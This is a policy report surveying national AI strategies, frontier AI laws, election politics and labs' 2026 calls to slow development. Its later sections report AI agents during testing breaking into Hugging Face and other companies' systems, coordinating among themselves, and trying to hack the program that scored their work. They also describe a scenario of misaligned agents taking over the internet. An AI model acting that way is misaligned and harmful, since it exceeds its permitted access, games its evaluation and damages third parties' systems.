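American leaders had presented AI as a contest well before 2022. China's 2017 AI plan alarmed Washington, and in 2019 Trump signed an order called *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

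Biden gave safety more weight in his executive order of 30 October 2023, which appears in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The first of its eight principles was that AI "must be safe and secure", and it called for standardised evaluations. Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report the training and their safety test results to the government. The reports took some effort but did not delay a release. The order also kept the earlier goal of US leadership in AI.

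Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to the text reproduced by CounselStack. The Republican platform had promised the revocation in July 2024, so DeepSeek's R1, released the same day Trump revoked the order, cannot have caused his decision. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, later cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke it.

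Trump released his AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. In the copy posted by Ernest Chiang, the plan opens by describing a race "to achieve global dominance", and its introduction calls it "our roadmap to victory". At the launch, Trump said America was going to win the race, according to CIO Dive. The plan lists more than 90 federal actions, most of them meant to remove regulation, speed up data centre construction or sell American technology abroad. Under the plan, the government would also test frontier models for national security risks.

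In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also tied some federal funding to states' willingness to avoid conflicting laws, but exempted areas such as child safety. The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

### Early access to frontier models

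On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for examining new models.

- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests.
- Developers can ask whether a model they are still building meets that threshold.
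- If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
- Developers and officials choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

Under Trump's AI order, the 30 days of early government access to a model come before trusted partners receive it, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) instead described the period as coming before the model's broader release. Developers can decline to take part, though, and the order rules out using the system to create a mandatory licence.

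Trump had abandoned an earlier signing on 21 May, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The May draft reportedly allowed for a 90-day review, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Concern about keeping a lead therefore seems to have shortened the review without stopping it.

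Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* credited three officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, with reviving the order, and reported that Sacks had tried to stop it. Mondaq (2026), a legal publisher, attributed the change to the arrival of more capable frontier models. Both accounts suggest that officials were driven more by alarm about cyberattacks than by pressure from voters.

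The order was a real change for an administration that had resisted anything likely to slow AI down, but several developers had already agreed on 5 May to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to their models before release, according to the consultancy EY. The policy analyst Dave Kasten, quoted by Transformer, thought the 30 days a reasonable compromise but asked how much officials would learn about models that labs use internally. Anthropic had been using its Mythos model for about a month before the government knew of it. Dean Ball, another analyst, objected that the order prepared the way for licensing and said its details should not be secret.

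The order mentions "global AI dominance" once and leading the world once, but it does not mention China, a race or safety. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists staying the global leader among the order's aims. Trump had accepted a check on frontier models but kept the goal of dominance.

### China's plans and rules

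In 2017, China's government planned to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its plan also called for safety assessments, laws and ethical standards.

China issued draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and the final rules took effect in August. Companies offering these services to the public had to protect personal data and prevent banned political content, and some had to pass a security assessment. The final rules were softer than the draft and exempted research that companies did not offer to the public. ChatGPT probably explains the speed, but China had already adopted rules on AI-generated images, audio and text on 25 November 2022, five days before the chatbot's release.

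In August 2025 China's government set out AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. Its target is for more than 70% of the population to use AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The programme does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The latest five-year plan, from March 2026, does mention exploring paths to general AI, but the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power for that purpose.

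China has also competed over international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point plan for global AI governance, three days after Trump's Action Plan. Scheduling is a simpler explanation than intent for most of this timing, although The Loop's *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* argues that it was no coincidence. Li spoke at an annual conference in Shanghai, and Trump's January order had given officials 180 days, until 22 July, to write the American plan.

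On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Because the standards would cover development as well as use, they could affect how labs train models. But China put an AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024, then left it off in 2025, so the promise is weak evidence of new limits on labs.

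### European gigafactories

In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, the European Commission called for at least €20 billion a year in AI investment from governments and companies combined, and the EU set up a joint programme to build supercomputers. According to Stanford HAI, the number of state-backed AI computing clusters in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, largely because of such programmes. These figures count machines in operation, so they are better evidence of spending than announcements.

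In February 2025 the Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for four AI "gigafactories", large computing centres for training advanced models. By November 2026 it planned seven for about €30 billion, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. The planned €30 billion depends partly on private investors and is roughly a twentieth of what the four big American technology companies expect to spend in 2026.

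The European Commission's motive has shifted towards independence. The stated aim of its June 2026 plan was to depend less on American and Asian suppliers. The plan would triple the EU's data centre capacity and require governments to store critical data with EU-owned cloud companies.

### Britain from safety host to growth plan

Britain's 2021 strategy was a ten-year plan to make the country a "global AI superpower". Sunak kept that ambition while presenting Britain as a leader in AI safety. In 2023 his government promised about £900 million for a new generation of computing, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

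The Labour government elected in July 2024 soon shelved £1.3 billion of its predecessor's computing projects, arguing that the money did not exist. In January 2025 it adopted an AI Opportunities Action Plan and promised a twentyfold increase in public AI computing by 2030. That June it revived the Edinburgh supercomputer with up to £750 million. The two governments wanted similar machines, but the changes delayed the project by almost a year.

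Burnham's November 2026 proposals made human control of AI central to British policy again, without replacing the growth plan. In Britain, as in the United States in June, renewed interest in safety did not reduce the pursuit of capacity.

### India's AI mission

India published its first AI strategy in June 2018 and its principles for responsible AI in February 2021, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The 2018 strategy focused on uses such as healthcare, farming and education.

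In March 2024 India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, worth 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The largest share, 45.6 billion rupees, was for computing power that Indian companies and researchers could rent cheaply. Work on safe and trusted AI received 0.2 billion rupees. The mission started slowly, and the government cut its first-year budget from 5.5 billion rupees to 1.7 billion.

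### Money for capacity and for testing

| Government | Capacity | Was it spent? | Safety testing | Was it spent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $39 billion for chip factories (2022) | Partly | Up to $10 million for its safety institute (2024); $100 million a year in a draft bill (2026) | First sum funded; second only proposed |
| China | 344 billion yuan chip fund (2024) | Investors pay in over several years | No clear public figure | Unknown |
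| EU | About €30 billion for gigafactories (2026) | Planned | About €9 million for outside testing help (2025) | Offered in contracts |
| Britain | Up to £750 million for a supercomputer (2025) | Committed, not yet fully spent | Initial £100 million (2023), later about £66 million a year | Funds a working institute |
| India | 45.6 billion rupees for computing (2024) | Partly | 0.2 billion rupees (2024) | Partly |

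Governments budgeted far more for computing than for AI safety. India allocated over 220 times as much to computing as to safe and trusted AI. Britain's ratio is the lowest in the table because its testing institute is unusually well funded. Equal budgets would make little sense, because chips and buildings cost far more than staff who test software. The figures also cover different periods, and the EU's leaves out the salaries of its own officials.

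Some of the largest AI pledges announced by governments contain little public money. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* lists $117 billion from France and $100 billion from Saudi Arabia, but the French total is mostly private investment. The $500 billion OpenAI-led project that Trump announced in January 2025 is also mostly private investment.

Actual American spending is a clearer test of ChatGPT's influence. The yearly totals below are calculated from Stanford HAI's cumulative figures for federal AI contracts and grants.

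| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal spending on AI ($ billion) | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Change | +53% | +97% | +64% | +22% | +20% |

Federal spending on AI kept rising after ChatGPT's release, but more slowly than before. Agencies set budgets a year or more ahead, so a response to ChatGPT might not appear in 2023 spending but would be more likely to appear in 2024. Congress approved the chip factory grants in August 2022, three months before the release. By comparison, private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025.

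In 2024 alone, Britain awarded 28% of the total value of its AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, and Germany awarded 40%. The increase may be real, but these data can't show how much governments spent, because European records often list a contract's maximum value instead of the amount paid, and they leave out grants.

### What changed the strategies

Changes of government explain the sharpest turns in policy. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, calls Trump's election a pivotal moment in a wider shift from discussing safety to demanding action. In Britain, Labour cancelled the Conservatives' computing plans and later replaced them. But changes of government cannot explain China's plans under Xi, or the EU's growing investment under von der Leyen, who has led the Commission since 2019.

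Rivals' announcements influenced states' long-term aims more than the timing of particular decisions. China's 2017 AI plan prompted American warnings, and DeepSeek gave Trump's advisers a new argument for a decision he had already made. In Europe, dependence on American companies probably mattered more than any single announcement.

Public concern is the weakest explanation for national AI strategies. Trump spoke of AI dominance despite widespread public unease about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg judged that the American approach matched public preferences least, even among Americans, and that the EU's matched them most. They surveyed people only once, so their results cannot show whether the EU was following its citizens or happened to agree with them.

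The government had not changed when it issued the June 2026 order, and the president still wanted to win, but officials had become more worried about what new models could do to computer networks. This supports the focus hypothesis if "attention" means the attention of officials. The null hypothesis is also a good explanation, because the models themselves had improved.

### Industrial policy or racing

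Government investment in AI counts as racing only if fear of a rival drives it. Many national AI plans look similar to past subsidies for steel, aircraft and broadband, which did not start an arms race. A country may want its own data centres to create jobs, or to keep hospitals running if a foreign supplier cuts off service.

By that standard, most of the 95 countries with strategies are not racing. India would have reasons to offer researchers cheap computing even if no other country were advancing. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, studied 1,041 documents from international bodies and argued that most of the world is working on domestic solutions to shared problems, while Western governments focus on a contest between two powers. China's AI Plus also resembles industrial policy, because it mainly promotes using AI throughout the economy.

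Governments' motives are often mixed. *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (PEASEC, 2025), which summarises research at the Technical University of Darmstadt, describes a middle ground in which governments combine economic and security interests with a desire for status. *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025) calls this a "geopolitical innovation race", argues that talk of an arms race distorts it, and identifies opportunities for cooperation that governments rarely used. The EU's gigafactories fit this pattern of mixed motives well, since they are partly insurance against dependence and partly an attempt to catch up.

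The objection is least convincing for the United States, where officials gave winning the AI race as a reason to remove limits. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that officials and companies use the supposed race to resist regulation. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Federal spending on AI is small next to private investment, so the federal government has contributed to racing mainly by reducing oversight and thereby accepting more risk.

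Such language can also affect rivals. Transformer reported that one Chinese participant at a Shanghai meeting in July 2025 said the Action Plan's opening line had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. A country that expects its rival to race has less reason to hold back, even if its own plans began as ordinary industrial policy.

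## Voters, legislators and binding AI laws

Elections and laws give the public its most direct influence over AI companies. Voters can remove legislators who ignore them, and a law can bind rival labs at once. By December 2026 the EU and three American states had laws on frontier models, while the US Congress had passed none.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Highest fine | Status in December 2026 |
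|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Keep a shutdown switch, pay for yearly audits, hold back models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeats | Vetoed in September 2024 |
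| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, $3 million for repeats | Takes effect in January 2027 |
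| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits | Civil fines | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 |

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but it had no specific duties for general-purpose models. Member states were already discussing such duties when ChatGPT came out, but the European Parliament wrote much more detailed ones in June 2023, and the final law of 2024 has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. That chapter is probably the clearest case of ChatGPT changing the content of a binding law.

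France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models in November 2023. They preferred voluntary codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral. The binding duties stayed in the law, and companies can now show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Meta refused to sign it in 2025.

The EU later postponed the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Technical standards were not ready, and European companies had lobbied for more time. The delay affected the rules closest to what worries most people, such as unfair treatment by an employer or a bank, but not the duties for frontier models, which address dangers that mostly concern experts.

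### California's veto and the law that followed

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from events such as a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and the state could have fined them if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

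Legislators had already softened the bill that August, partly at Anthropic's request. They removed a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for lying to it, and barred the attorney general from suing over poor precautions unless harm had occurred or was imminent. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law based on a model's size could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

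Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, exactly a year later. It neither requires a shutdown switch nor bans the release of dangerous models, and legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before the final vote. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Under SB 1047, a company that had spent $1 billion on compute for a model could have faced a first fine of $100 million.

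SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which was previously voluntary. But a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its default of pausing in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not forbid this.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators accepted changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes removed the prohibition and cut the fines by 90%. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, and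 it had opened registration for developers by November 2026, according to *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers, a trade publication.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. According to Transformer, the audits check whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is adequate. A lab whose framework commits it to little could therefore pass easily.

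Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company helped to pass all three state laws. He said it had favoured transparency because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, and badly aimed rules might have missed them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly defends required transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments are reasonable, but a lab gives up little by supporting rules that it already mostly follows.

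### Attempts to override state laws

Technology companies and their allies in Washington have tried since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. In May of that year the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on 1 July. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had abandoned a compromise with a shorter ban because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected. Congressional leaders considered adding an override of state AI laws to the annual defence act that December but left it out, and Trump turned to an executive order instead.

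The main federal bill would override some state AI laws and add new safety rules. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft in June 2026. The override covered state laws on developing models but not on using them. Transformer warned that it could still affect some child safety laws and would prevent states from tightening their rules on frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

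In return, the draft went further than any state law. The federal government would license the auditors, who would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate and recommend improvements. The June text did not require companies to follow the recommendations, though an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the introduced bill would.

Obernolte introduced the bill as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. According to the lawmakers' summary, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill adds incident reports and sets requirements based on a developer's size. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee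 vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems.

Publicity about the incident led to a proposed amendment within weeks, but not to a law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of them had reached the House floor. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterms, and Republican leaders were sceptical. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) identified Trump's opposition to regulation as another obstacle. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly have passed before the election was a weak one on the electricity costs of AI. Household bills were also voters' main concern.

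Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December, and the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), which summarised Politico's report.

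The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that the judge would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override the three state laws and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that dangerous models would probably become even harder to block.

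Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft did not give the Commerce Department the power to respond by setting standards. Hashim did find the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research.

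The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's public position. In his June essay, Amodei had compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that the government authorise and inspect private evaluators. He had also asked for protection against political favouritism, which may explain the role of the courts. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Trump administration and had reason to fear arbitrary treatment, but that does not explain why the draft would let evaluators certify themselves.

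Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz answered that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so a weak one is a poor starting point for negotiation. Cimino also admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would rewrite it. Amodei later said that he had not read the text and that his staff had gone further than intended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. As of December 2026, no member of Congress had introduced the draft.

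OpenAI's June policy blueprint supported mandatory government tests of the most capable models but opposed letting the testers approve or block a release.

### The Sanders proposal

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter bill on 23 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

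This is the only one of the American proposals that would directly slow frontier development. It would solve the problem of rivalry between American labs, since all of them would have to stop, but it could not bind labs in China. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the proposal. It was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress and had not passed by December, so Sanders and Casar will probably have to introduce it again.

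### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures that would restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

Voters were mostly concerned about local effects. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) cited energy bills, land use and local control, while *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasised utility costs and pollution. A resident who wants cheaper electricity has the same reason to oppose a data centre whether it trains a frontier model or stores photographs. Amodei sees the hostility as an outlet for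 wider economic anxiety about AI. Echelon's finding that opposition rose when a data centre was linked to AI gives his view some support, but either explanation could hold without voters fearing a catastrophe.

The results also overstate how many Americans would vote against data centres, because measures reach the ballot in places where opponents are already organised. Still, the votes could slow construction, because a company that loses a site may spend months finding another with land and a grid connection. The company can still build in a town with less opposition or abroad, so 40 defeats may prevent fewer than 40 data centres.

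State governments could have a larger effect. In Texas, a tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost the state nearly $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Ruddock quotes an organiser who said rural voters resented seeing money go to data centres while their schools closed. New York's legislature had passed a one-year moratorium by June, and Illinois had suspended its tax breaks. Labour unions, whose members build data centres, helped defeat restrictions in four other legislative fights, including one in Illinois.

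### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the midterms, mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put their total at $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also a major donor. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

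The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost even though his side spent more, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, which makes the result a poor test of what voters thought about regulation. Bores said the spending had helped "elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept.

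The Intercept found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of the rest of Leading the Future's general election money went to safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway, so a high overall success rate would not show that the spending affected results.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI groups backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of the money in those races came from the crypto industry, which spent $64 million on Ohio's Senate race alone. But White's list includes seven Republicans who lost after an AI group supported them in the primary or the general election. In South Carolina's Senate race, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat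 Annie Andrews after Andrews called her "Data Center Darline".

A strong year for Democrats explains those losses better than anger about AI does. Public First also supported some of the losing Republicans, and its clearest success was in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican who lost his seat. There is little evidence that either network changed a result. Super PACs can also influence legislators who fear becoming the next target. Election results don't measure that effect, though the defeats probably reduced the fear. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

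Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, although Smith (2026) noted in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main campaign issue. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, which suggests some investors expected tougher policy. Two weeks later, investors still paid more than the planned price for Anthropic's shares.

Trump can veto any new law, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that the veto would push Congress towards light regulation. But Congress can investigate without the president's signature, and Senator Ed Markey has already promised to send technology executives many subpoenas.

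### Enforcement under existing powers

Regulators have also used their existing powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Axios.

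Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models. The investigation shows that a government opposed to new AI rules may still enforce existing laws. The FTC can sue a company that misled customers about its safeguards, but it has no specific authority to license frontier models or set safety requirements for them.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to test general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers. The maximum fine for a company with Alphabet's 2025 revenue of about $400 billion would be about $12 billion. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other systems.

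Those cases may depend on an exemption for research and testing before a product goes on sale. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported that some lawyers think the exemption puts the incidents outside the law's scope. If they are right, the EU's strongest powers would not apply at the stage when these models caused damage.

### Coordination, local politics or light rules

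The laws on frontier models coordinate developers by requiring every large one to publish a framework and report incidents, whatever its rivals do. xAI, for example, cannot legally skip these steps to save time. Unlike the White House commitments, these requirements can be enforced. But legislators set the common standard close to what the more careful labs were already doing, and none of the laws in force limits the size of a training run or the speed of research.

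These laws may matter more later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to coordinate the pace of development when they can hide new capabilities. SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in models they use only internally, and Illinois's auditors will examine company practices from 2028. Rivals will not see all of this information, but a government could use it to check compliance with a future limit. The audits are still more than a year away, a long time when labs release several models a year.

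Public attention helped put these bills on the agenda, though this was mostly the work of legislators and safety groups. Governors and legislators then removed the most demanding parts of bills that few voters followed closely, as Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict. Industry lost when the issue was easy to understand, as with children's safety in the Senate's 99–1 vote or data centres near people's homes.

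The data centre votes are local politics and did not involve any lab agreeing to hold back because a rival would. They are still more likely than the safety laws to slow AI development, because labs need data centres to train models, whereas they can publish a safety framework without delaying one. If local opposition spreads to whole states, it could restrict American computing power without making models safer or limiting China.

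## The labs' call for a slowdown in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, seven weeks before the midterm elections, Dario Amodei published an essay asking every frontier lab to develop AI more slowly. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported him. Leaders of competing labs had jointly warned about AI in the extinction statement of May 2023, but this time they were also talking about changing their own conduct, while warnings about AI agents were in the news. If alarm can lead rivals to hold back together, there should be some sign of it in the labs' behaviour over the next three months.

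### From the test incidents to the essay

During the summer, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated and counted about 1,200 agents, according to *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026). The agents had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were trying to hack the program that scored their work, although nobody had asked them to.

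Other labs disclosed similar problems. Anthropic reported four cases between 30 July and 9 September. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. Because several labs were affected, none could easily blame the problem on one careless rival.

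In July, 1,171 lab employees had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Shengjia Zhao (Meta AI's chief scientist). Nearly half worked at Anthropic. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

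The statement called for the ability to slow down but did not say that anyone should do so yet, so people with different views could sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that companies had to coordinate to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In the coordination game described earlier, a lab willing to hold back if others do must first believe that they will. A public list of senior researchers from competing labs makes that easier to believe, though the signatories could not commit their employers to anything.

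In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's posts went viral (Shultz 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). Shultz thought it reached far more people than Amodei's earlier essays because even casual observers had become worried. The same week, before Amodei made his appeal, OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards (Gibson 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

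### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly able to help build its successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

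Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The pause letter of 2023 also came at a time of public alarm, but no major lab stopped training. By 2026 the models could do much more, and they had attacked real systems. This difference supports the null hypothesis about public attention. But Anthropic's commercial position had also changed. It was just releasing its first chatbot when the pause letter appeared, and by September 2026 it was ahead of its rivals.

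Amodei defined pacing as labs taking enough time to align and protect their models, with outsiders confirming that they had done so. Training and technical progress would continue. He proposed three steps.

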